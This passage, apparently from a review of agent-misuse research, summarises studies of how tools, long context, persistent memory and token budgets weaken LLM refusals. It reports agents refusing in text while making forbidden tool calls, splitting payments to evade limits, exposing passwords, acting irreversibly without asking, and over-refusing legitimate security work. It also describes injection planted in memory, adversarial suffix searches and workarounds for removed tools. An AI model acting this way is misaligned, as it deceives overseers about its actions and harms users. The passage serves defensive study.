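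Gupta and colleagues reported that an internal refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. They calculated this signal as the Leuven researchers did, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. The Leuven researchers also found that scores usually fell with tools, but the activations had moved about as far along random directions, so a lower score may partly be a side effect of the new format.

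An experiment by Gupta's team also suggests that the weaker signal is only part of the explanation. When they reset the signal to its value in chat, between 13 and 34 per cent of unsafe calls disappeared in four models, and 90 per cent in Gemma-3-27B, which had made few to begin with. Most of these calls disappeared because the model stopped calling tools, and only a few because it made a safer call.

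Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools. The Leuven team ran an automated search for text that would make the model comply when added to a request. They used only requests that the model had refused both with tools and in chat. With Qwen3-32B, the search succeeded on 92 per cent of requests with tools and 8 per cent in chat. The gap was large for most of the seven models tested, but each test used only 8 to 12 requests. None of this work identifies which stage of training creates the weakness.

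The content a tool returns can also affect whether a model refuses. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), the probability that Qwen-2.5-7B would begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal was 0.83 without a web page and 0.18 after it had fetched one on the same subject. After it fetched an unrelated page of the same length, the probability was 0.77, so the tool call itself had little effect. These averages cover 50 requests on which the effect had already appeared, so the effect is probably smaller for harmful requests in general.

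### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can refuse in its written reply and still carry out the forbidden action through a tool in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested for this in six of the most capable models available in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and the Chinese models GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models used simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and law. Most of the harmful scenarios used known adversarial prompts, while others asked directly for forbidden data. The researchers varied the system prompt and analysed 17,420 runs, almost 3,900 of them with legitimate requests.

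Under system prompts that stressed safety, the models refused in text but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5 per cent of the harmful runs under those prompts. All six models did this at least once. It was much more common when the system prompt encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2 then refused in text 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 7 per cent. A company that monitored only written replies would have missed most of GPT-5.2's forbidden calls in those runs.

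The results are harder to interpret because the researchers scored the last written reply, which came after the tool calls. A model could have looked up private records, recognised the problem and then declined to pass them on. That would be better than revealing the records, but the lookup would already have happened. If the tool had sent a payment, the refusal would have come too late to stop it.

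This work had no chat-only condition, so it cannot show how much tools lowered refusal, although later researchers cite it as a comparison between chat and tools. It does show that written refusals are unreliable evidence of what an agent has done. Cartagena and Teixeira also mention an earlier experiment in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat, but people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the browser was not the only change.

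As with Command R7B, the comparison of the six models is hard to interpret. Without special safety instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of harmful runs, while the others did so in between 21 and 33 per cent. But Claude made no tool calls in 74 per cent of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, every model avoided forbidden ones less than a quarter of the time. Making no calls is a good outcome for preventing misuse, but it does not show that the model can tell a permitted call from a forbidden one.

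### Blocked calls and continued attempts

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested what happens when ordinary software blocks forbidden tool calls and removes personal data from the tools' results. Under the neutral system prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to private data appearing in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of runs with a forbidden attempt did not fall measurably, though the experiment could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 points.

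The second result is close to inevitable given the design, because a failed call was a model's first sign of the block, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. Models might still try less often if told about the block in advance, or stop after the first failure. The result does show that blocking can reduce harm by lowering the chance of completion in the earlier expression, even when the chance of refusal stays the same. If the software fails to recognise a forbidden call, the model may well make it.

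Knowing that controls exist could make a model less careful. In one run, Claude noted in its written reasoning that it was being manipulated and listed reasons not to cooperate. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, saying that the tools had their own access controls. The software blocked the requests. A single run cannot show how often this happens, but an administrator would be unwise to treat the model's refusal and the software's block as independent protections.

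### Rule-breaking without a malicious user

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether agents keep to a spending limit. The policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a payment to get around the limit. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the amount was over the limit, but with a payment tool, it made two transfers of $1,000.

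The experiment ran 250 prompts through Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in three settings, for 1,500 runs in total. The models had no tools in the first setting, tools that let forbidden payments go through in the second, and tools that blocked them in the third. With tools, Llama broke the limit or tried to in 63 per cent of plain requests and in 85 per cent of those that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's figures were 0 and 76 per cent. The abstract calls both models perfectly compliant in text, but in the detailed results Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18 per cent of cases.

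This result shows how well a model obeys a rule, because the prompts were ordinary business requests from users with no harmful aim. The refusal rate for fraudsters could be quite different. The text-only setting was also an easier test, since a model that cannot move money can break the rule only by giving bad advice. The result still matters to the joinery firm because, if its assistant can pay suppliers, a limit written in the prompt may not hold. The firm would then need to build the limit into the payment software.

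Yu and colleagues also found that, on requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of cases where software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41 per cent of cases where it did not. They attribute the difference to enforcement, but enforcement cannot explain it because the lower figure comes from the setting without enforcement. The 82 per cent figure is consistent with the other evidence that models keep attempting forbidden actions when software blocks them.

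### Newer models and models that reason first

The largest measured falls in refusal come from open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The Leuven team also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so that each model answered without first working through the request in writing. This may have exaggerated the fall in refusals. In the AgentHarm experiments, a prompt to reason before each action raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9 to 61.7 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2 to 93.2 per cent. But Cartagena and Teixeira let their models reason and still found cases where a model refused in writing and made the forbidden tool call anyway.

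Newer models can refuse most AgentHarm tasks even when they have tools. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports refusal rates of 84.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 95.5 per cent for gpt-oss-120b before any safeguards were added. These figures come from a keyword search of the replies for phrases such as "I cannot", which can appear beside a harmful call, as the contradictions in GPT-5.2's runs showed. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models to refuse similar requests.

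The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests. When the model operated a graphical interface, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". It concluded that its standard training was probably less effective for this kind of use. Claude Opus 4.5 had given similar results. This evidence is important because it comes from the developer and concerns a leading commercial model, although the tests were only a pilot.

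Later cards suggest that refusal in agents can improve, though not steadily. In tests of cyber misuse through Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 performed between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but handled them better when the system prompt included safety instructions.

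These comparisons between generations show that a developer can train the same kind of agent to refuse more, so it is unsafe to apply the Leuven percentages to a current commercial assistant. The comparisons do not measure the effect of the tools themselves. Sonnet 5's refusals improved, but it also declined more legitimate security work than Sonnet 4.6 did. A provider that relies on stricter refusal for everyone therefore denies some honest programmers help they may need.

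## Experiments on longer context and persistent memory

A longer context window and persistent memory change what a model reads before it responds, but not the actions it can take. They could still increase misuse by making the model less likely to refuse, better at long tasks, or able to carry information from one session to the next. Evidence for one of these effects is of little use in judging the other two, and a model sometimes becomes less capable as it becomes less likely to refuse.

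### Refusal and ability in a padded context

The simplest way to test length is to give a model the same task with more and more irrelevant text around it. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did this with the AgentHarm tasks, in which a model works with imitation tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, about the length of two novels, and tested four models. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that a failure would probably be due to length and not to the task. These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

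| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent | Fell from 80 to 40 per cent |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80 per cent to 10 or 40 per cent | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high throughout, up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

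Hadeliya and colleagues give two refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens. In their abstract they put it at about 10 per cent, but in their results section they write that it had halved, which would make it about 40 per cent. On either figure, the model accepted at least three times as many harmful tasks as before. But it could hardly carry them out, as its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks had dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. In the earlier expression for expected harm, a higher chance of acceptance makes little difference if the chance of completion is close to zero.

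With a longer context, GPT-4.1-nano refused more and became less capable. Its acceptance rate fell from about 95 to 60 per cent, which is 0.63 of the original, and its score on harmless tasks halved. Together these drops would reduce its score on harmful tasks to 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.32 of the original, which matches the measured fall of about threefold. Lost ability therefore contributed somewhat more than extra refusals. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 scored higher on harmful tasks with a longer context. Its score rose slightly up to 50,000 tokens, while its refusal rate dipped, and then returned to about its starting level.

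Models may refuse tasks in very long contexts for reasons other than harm. Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training caused part of the rise in other models' refusals. A small share of refusals came only after at least one tool call. That share grew with context length, especially in Grok 4 Fast, so the model could have done more of the task before refusing.

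The padding contained nothing useful, so the experiment measured how length affects a model, but not how more relevant material could help it. A fraudster would fill the context window with stolen emails needed for the fraud. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task, as old material would in a long session, and GPT-4.1-nano did better with ordinary prose than with random tokens. The table therefore probably overstates how much ability models lose in normal use. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may stay competent over much longer contexts. A model that lost its refusals in long contexts, as Grok 4 Fast did, but kept its ability would be considerably more dangerous.

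### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Context length may matter more when the harmful aim is hard to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave 15 models 100 harmful requests in two forms. The request was either stated in full in one passage or implied by several passages that the model had to combine to infer the aim. Both forms ended with a neutral question. The passages appeared either on their own or scattered through extracts from books, in contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

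Another model judged the answers and marked one as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful aim. "Safe" answers therefore include vague and incomplete ones as well as refusals. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for some of the models. The figures for inferred aims are averages over three kinds of inference.

| Model | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
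|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 99 | 89 | 48 |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 95 | 55 | 42 |

Most of the fall came from having to infer the aim, which reduced safe answers from 100 to 55 per cent. Adding 64,000 tokens of context reduced them by another 13 points. With inferred aims, 12 of the 15 models gave fewer safe answers at 64,000 tokens than with no added text, while three gave more. The average at 16,000 tokens was already 43 per cent, almost as low as at 64,000. Cutting the context window to a quarter of its size, one of the restrictions O'Brien and colleagues proposed, would therefore have made almost no difference in this test. Sixteen thousand tokens is about 12,000 words, and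 a much smaller window would be useless for a year's invoices.

The models could usually work out the aim. When Fu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b harmless aims split up in the same way, it reconstructed 95 to 100 per cent of them at every context length. At 64,000 tokens, it gave safe answers to only 40 to 53 per cent of the harmful aims, depending on the kind of inference.

Responses were much safer when the models reasoned more before answering. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers in 12 per cent of cases on its lowest reasoning setting, 40 per cent on the middle one and 63 per cent on the highest. The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests that this is because a model that reasons less more often fails to recognise a harmful aim. At 16,000 tokens, 73 per cent of its responses on the lowest setting were unsafe for this reason, compared with 13 per cent on the highest. A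 company that limits a model's reasoning to save money may therefore weaken its refusals more than it would by offering a longer context window.

Extra safety training also helped. In a small open-weight model, one method raised the share of safe answers about inferred aims from 34 to 82 per cent, but it also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts from under 2 to 41 per cent.

In 2024, researchers found that very long prompts containing many examples could make attacks on models more successful. Fu and colleagues cite later work suggesting that length matters even when the added text is harmless or meaningless. But in the padding experiment, the same random tokens lowered refusal in one model and raised it in another. Fu's team tested written answers without tools, so their results cannot show whether an agent would carry out an aim it had inferred.

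### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Persistent memory usually adds much less text than this, but the text is about the user. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether true and harmless memories make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Their test, PS-Bench, uses the conversation histories of ten fictional users, who talk about their routines, hobbies, work and plans. Each history was processed by five different memory systems, which are software that decides what to store and what to put back into the context.

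The researchers then asked 750 harmful questions in eight categories, including self-harm, medical and financial wrongdoing, and hate speech. For each question, the memory system retrieved three memories. The researchers compared the answers with those from the same model given the same instructions but no information about the user. An automatic detector counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the premise of the request and gave usable detail. The detector agreed with human judges on 96.3 per cent of 160 sampled answers.

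| Model | Harmful answers without memory (%) | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 to 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 to 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 to 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 to 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 to 30.9 |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The smallest increase was about one sixth, in GPT-4o-mini, and the largest was more than threefold, in DeepSeek-V3.2. For financial wrongdoing, the category closest to the fraudster's request, GPT-4o's rate rose from 5 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent. In some categories the rate hardly changed. For questions about abuse, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers 52 per cent of the time without memory and between 47 and 53 per cent of the time with it.

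These percentages do not account for severity. The questions include how to cheat on taxes and how to get someone fired, and a bad answer to the second would do limited damage. Each question stood alone and the assistants had no tools, so PS-Bench measures willingness to answer. It does not test whether memory helps a hostile user finish a job that takes weeks. Such a user could also keep a file of standing instructions, as one criminal did.

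### Why related memories have the largest effect

Memories about a user can lead an assistant to interpret a harmful request as innocent, which Guo and colleagues call "intent legitimation". In one example, an assistant that remembered a user's hiking trips treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and answered it in detail. A filter for malicious content would not have removed any of the memories, because none of them was false or hostile.

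To see which memories increase harmful answers, the researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme (illness, depression, loneliness, irritability or money troubles) to some users' histories. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, while the rate in other categories stayed about the same or fell. For example, money troubles give a person an understandable reason to ask about money, and this context led the model to answer requests it should have declined.

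Guo's team concluded that the relevance of retrieved memories matters more than their quantity, though quantity also seems to matter. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, retrieving ten memories instead of one raised the rate of harmful answers from 25.1 to 31.2 per cent in one memory system and from 26.4 to 31.9 per cent in another. A larger set is more likely to include a memory that fits the request, so the effect of quantity may partly be an effect of relevance. Adding a written profile of the user's character raised the rate by about another six percentage points.

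The researchers also looked at the activations of Qwen3-8B. Activations for harmful requests lay close to those for known harmful examples, but adding memories, in this case a few sentences about someone's life, moved them towards those for harmless examples. This resembles the weaker refusal signal that Gupta and colleagues found when models had tools.

The effect was larger for some users than others. The team wrote 1,986 further requests that fitted each user's circumstances, such as a car they owned or a trip they had planned. Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 11 per cent of these without memory and to 25 per cent with it, averaged over three memory systems. The rate with memory was 37 per cent for a user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and 14 per cent for a user whose conversations were about everyday routine.

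A malicious account holder could exploit this without technical skill. They could spend months telling an assistant about an invented bookkeeping business, so that a later request to change the bank details on 300 invoices appears to have an innocent explanation. PS-Bench did not test invented histories, but a model influenced by a true history would probably also be influenced by a plausible false one.

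### Memory designs that help in one test and hurt in another

Memory systems differ in how much detail they keep. Mem0, which extracts short facts from a conversation, produced the smallest increase in harmful answers in four of the five models. In the fifth, GPT-4o, the smallest increase came from A-Mem, which keeps detailed notes and produced the largest increase in Qwen3-8B. Guo and colleagues suggest that abstract memories are safer because they give the model less material for justifying a request.

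Research on accidents suggests the opposite. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether office assistants become less safe as harmless memories build up. They used simulated work at a medical practice and a university registrar's office, and real emails from the energy company Enron. At regular intervals they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same ordinary requests with and without the memory. They counted a failure only when the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from a stored item.

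Failures generally became more common as memory grew. In the simulated offices, failure rates reached 30 to 50 per cent for designs that searched the whole history, and mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for one that used only recent items. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a trial run, so these rates do not reflect everyday use. The trend remained when they shuffled the order of past interactions, which suggests that the accumulated content was mainly responsible.

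Memory systems that stored summaries tended to do worse than those that kept the original words. In one case, a system merged two employees' severance payments into a general range, and the assistant then told a third employee to expect a specific sum that nobody had authorised.

The two findings on detail are compatible because they concern different failures. A detailed memory can provide a cover story for a harmful request, while a summary can mix up facts about different people. An administrator who chose a memory system based on only one of these tests could worsen the problem found in the other. Retrieving fewer items, or only recent ones, appears safer in both tests but makes the memory less useful.

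Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar trend in agents that can read files and run commands on a user's computer. They placed marked passwords in the files and gave the agents 20 routine programming jobs, with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes in memory. In all seven combinations of model and agent software, the agents exposed the passwords more often as the notes grew longer. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10 per cent in one agent program and 30 per cent in another, so the software mattered as well as the model. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that in simulated high-stakes tasks, agents' own notes from harmless sessions led them to take irreversible actions without asking the user.

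No one in these experiments was trying to do harm, but the results are relevant to misuse. Any outsider who can see the agent's output could use an exposed password, and an agent that has stopped asking for confirmation is easier to exploit.

### Reminders and divided memory

Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the assistant, before answering, looks for memories that could make the request seem justified. If it finds any, it writes itself a short reminder not to treat personal information as a reason to be less cautious. The memories stay in the context, so the assistant can still use them for other purposes.

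With GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested, the reminder reduced harmful answers from 28.7 to 19.6 per cent in MemOS, from 28.5 to 19.4 in MemU and from 29.7 to 24.1 in A-Mem. The reduced rates in MemOS and MemU are below the model's 23.1 per cent with no memory, so the reminder probably made the model more cautious in general, as well as counteracting the memories.

The researchers tested whether the reminder made the assistants less accurate by asking them about past conversations. MemOS and MemU answered about as well as before. A-Mem's accuracy score fell from 30.0 to 24.4 in one of the paper's tables and to 21.2 in another. The questions were about facts, such as what a user had said and when, so the test does not show whether the reminder would make an assistant turn away someone with an honest question about debt or medication.

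Another option is to organise the memories by subject. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted each user's memories under headings such as health, finance and employment, instead of giving the model one long list. They did not change the model or the memories themselves. They tested this on *PersistBench* (2026), which measures whether memories from one part of a person's life affect answers about another.

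With a plain list, this kind of leakage occurred in an average of 56.2 per cent of cases across seven models. A fixed set of headings reduced it by 5.7 percentage points. Letting the sorting model add its own headings reduced it by 8.8 points, and the assistants also became slightly better at using relevant memories. Leakage fell the most in DeepSeek-V3.2, from 69 to 55 per cent. A stricter method, which withheld every memory that did not closely resemble the question, cut leakage to 24.4 per cent. But the assistants then failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3 per cent of cases, compared with 23.3 per cent with the plain list.

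Hannoon and colleagues did not test harmful requests, and there is reason to doubt that headings would help much with them. Least privilege would suggest showing the model only the memories needed to answer the question, but in PS-Bench those memories did the most to excuse a harmful request. If a user with money troubles asks how to commit fraud, the troubles and the question both belong under finance, so headings would not separate them. Headings also had almost no effect on the models' tendency to agree with a user's stored beliefs, which remained at about 95 per cent. That tendency resembles intent legitimation more than leakage does, because in both the model gives too much weight to what it knows about the user.

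### Instructions that an outsider plants in memory

Memory can also extend an outsider's attack into later sessions. For example, a supplier's email might falsely state that the joinery firm wants copies of its outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. If the harness saves this as one of the bookkeeper's preferences, the assistant may leak every later invoice instead of just one.

The planted text gains credibility when it is stored in memory, because a later session treats a stranger's words as part of what the assistant knows about its user. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe such memory as "silently authoritative" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. A bookkeeper who checks incoming email carefully may never think to check the assistant's notes.

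For this to work, the memory system has to store the instruction and retrieve it later, and the model then has to follow it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured each step. The researchers put one hostile instruction into a tool's output during an agent's first task, then gave the agent a series of ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. The table shows the results for simple instructions that they had not refined to suit a particular system.

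| Memory system | Stored the instruction (% of runs) | Retrieved it (% of later tasks) | Acted on it (% of later tasks) | Acted on it at least once (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so they differed mainly in what they retrieved. A-MEM searches detailed notes of past sessions, while Graphiti returns short statements about how things are related, which often left out the instruction. Even when the instruction was retrieved, the model acted on it less than a quarter of the time. Letta was unusual in that the instruction affected few runs but nearly as large a share of tasks, which suggests that once it affected a run, it kept affecting tasks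 in that run.

In the session where the agent first read the instruction, it obeyed in 21 to 25 per cent of runs. The rate was lower in later tasks, but there can be many of them. If the bookkeeper gives the assistant 20 more tasks and it acts on the instruction in 8 per cent of them, the supplier can expect 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 harmful actions, in addition to about 0.2 from the first session. Persistence gives one hostile document more chances to cause harm, even if the model's tendency to obey does not change.

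The researchers planted the instruction when the memory was empty, which favours the attacker. In a further test with mixed tasks, they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then acted on the instruction in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never did so with Letta. Old memories competed with the planted one for retrieval. A new account may therefore be more vulnerable than one used for months. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the opposite pattern for accidents.

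Stored text may also influence a model more than the same words in a prompt. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini with stored preferences for insecure coding practices. The share of code with security flaws rose by 11.0 to 15.3 percentage points. When the same text appeared in the user's prompt, the increase was only 7.0 to 8.3 points, and the assistants gave more warnings. A programmer who never saw the stored preference would therefore receive less secure code with fewer warnings.

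Microsoft (2026) reported that outside companies were already trying to plant lasting recommendations of their own products in the memory of several assistants. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, Microsoft found more than 50 prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies, in 60 days. The aim was advertising, and the figures do not show how many attempts succeeded.

### What Anthropic tested before release

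In *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it tested memory before extending it to individual subscribers in October 2025. The tests covered whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations, make Claude too accommodating, or help users get around its safeguards. The last two are close to what PS-Bench measures. Anthropic found responses that needed improvement and adjusted how memory worked, but it published no figures, so nobody outside the company can compare Claude's memory with the systems in PS-Bench.

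The design at that time included a separate memory for each project. This separates memories more strongly than headings in a list do, because memories from one project do not enter conversations in another. A hostile instruction in a supplier's email would stay inside the project where the assistant read it.

In August 2026, Anthropic gave chat and Cowork, its agent for work such as preparing documents and budgets, a single memory. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not save anything that violates the company's usage policy or, by default, information about health, beliefs and similar subjects. The first rule could stop a fraudster from storing an openly criminal plan. The second would exclude some of the memories that excused harmful requests in PS-Bench, such as those about illness or depression. Anthropic does not list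 money troubles among these subjects, and a bookkeeper's supposed preference about where to send invoices would look like ordinary business information.

Users can read and delete each stored item, so an honest user has a chance to notice a planted instruction. But a note saved during a chat can now also influence an agent that works on the user's behalf. PS-Bench did not test such agents, and the announcement does not describe any tests of the shared memory.

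## Measurements of what tools and longer runs add to an agent's ability

A model that accepts a harmful task can still fail at it. To measure how much a tool or a longer run improves its chance of success, evaluators test the same model on a set of exercises while changing one feature of its harness, such as removing a tool or raising the token budget (the total number of tokens the agent may use in a run). Most of this work uses security exercises, because software can check whether the agent succeeded. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the agent must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text.

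### Removing a tool but leaving the software

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission. Three of these bodies gave two open-weight models, labelled E and F, 79 tasks from the Intercode test and 40 harder ones from Cybench. Each model normally had a command-line tool, for typing instructions to the operating system, and a Python tool, for running programs. It attempted each task ten times, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In one set of normal runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5 and 8.2 per cent.

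The evaluators then removed either the Python tool or the command-line tool. Both programs stayed installed on the agent's machine, so the agent lost only the direct way to call them. Success rates fell somewhat. Model E's success rate fell most without the command-line tool, while for Model F it made little difference which tool was missing. A statistical analysis across all the variations found no significant effect from removing either tool.

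When a tool was removed, the agents usually did the same work with one they still had. Without the Python tool, they started Python from the command line, and without the command-line tool, they ran system commands from a Python program. When the command-line tool was gone, Model F also used a text editor nearly twice as often, and Model E used one seven times as often.

These detours used a lot of tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool raised token use 13-fold in Model E and 120-fold in Model F. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Model F used 372 million extra tokens, so a 120-fold rise would mean it had previously used only about 3 million on the whole test. Yet about 4 per cent of its Intercode runs reached the 2.5-million-token limit, and two such runs would exceed that total. The exact multiples are therefore doubtful, though both models clearly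 used far more tokens for a similar result.

Some of the extra work may come from the instructions, which still told the agents that they had the missing tool, and the agents sometimes tried to call it. An administrator who removes a tool would normally remove its description too. That would prevent the failed calls, but it might also make the agent less likely to look for Python elsewhere.

A restriction like this works only if the administrator also removes any other permissions that provide the same function. If the joinery firm switches off its assistant's Python tool but leaves it a command line on a computer with Python installed, the assistant can still execute code. The administrator would have to check what each remaining tool can do, whatever its name. Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling Python in future tests, or stopping Python programs from issuing system commands.

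Because the agents could execute code in every condition, the exercise does not measure how much code execution adds compared with text alone. It does not isolate the effect of file access either, since both tools can read and write files. To isolate that effect, evaluators would have to block file reads and writes in the operating system while still letting programs run.

The evidence on better file tools is limited and indirect. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on software tasks. Codex has a more sophisticated file editor than METR's own general-purpose harnesses, and Claude Code can start helper agents to search files or plan. Neither model did significantly better than in METR's harnesses. Once an agent has a basic way to run commands, refining its tools seems to add much less than giving it that ability did.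 However, the agents worked without human help, and companies design Codex and Claude Code mainly for people who check in on the work.

### When more tokens help

A token budget limits how long an agent can work, so a provider could also use it as a restriction. In the joint exercise, the evaluators took completed runs and counted how many would have succeeded under smaller limits, down to 10,000 tokens. Model F had solved over half of the Intercode tasks by 125,000 tokens. For both models and both tests, success rates levelled off before one million tokens.

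Model E used up its token budget in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million hardly helped. In 28.9 per cent of its runs, it repeated exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. Model F did this in 12.4 per cent of its runs and more often gave up early.

Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had led the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, published a very different result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage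 points.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to more models and tasks. One of its exercises was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the table, "still rising" means that success at the largest budget was growing by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

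| Exercise | Largest budget (tokens) | Models | Effect of more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercode and Cybench, in the joint exercise | 5 million | Two open-weight models | Flat before 1 million |
| AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | Ten, from April 2025 to April 2026 | Still rising in all ten |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | Five, from September 2025 to April 2026 | Still rising in three |

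The difficulty of the tasks explains part of the difference. A curve can flatten because the agent has already solved what it can, as on Intercode, or because it is stuck, as on Cybench. Extra tokens help only with tasks that are within the agent's ability but take a long time. The joint exercise may have included few such tasks for the models it used, and its limit of 5 million tokens ruled out solutions that needed 10 million or more.

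AISI and Irregular also found that older models gained less from a large token budget, because they lost track of their progress and failed to recover from mistakes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, levelled off after a few steps, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off near the end of the attack. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because even OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks.

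Outside security, the benefit of more tokens varies a good deal. In McFadyen's tests, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on hard mathematics problems, while going from 16 to 30 million on a set of software repairs added only 0.3 points. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens on its software tasks, the result barely changed. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. A fraudster's agent can check that 300 altered invoices open correctly, but not whether a bookkeeper will believe them.

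These long runs did not need an equally large context window. When a run in McFadyen's main experiment passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, and the agent continued. Offering only a small context window would therefore not prevent a run of many millions of tokens if the provider let a harness summarise and continue.

### A token limit as a restriction

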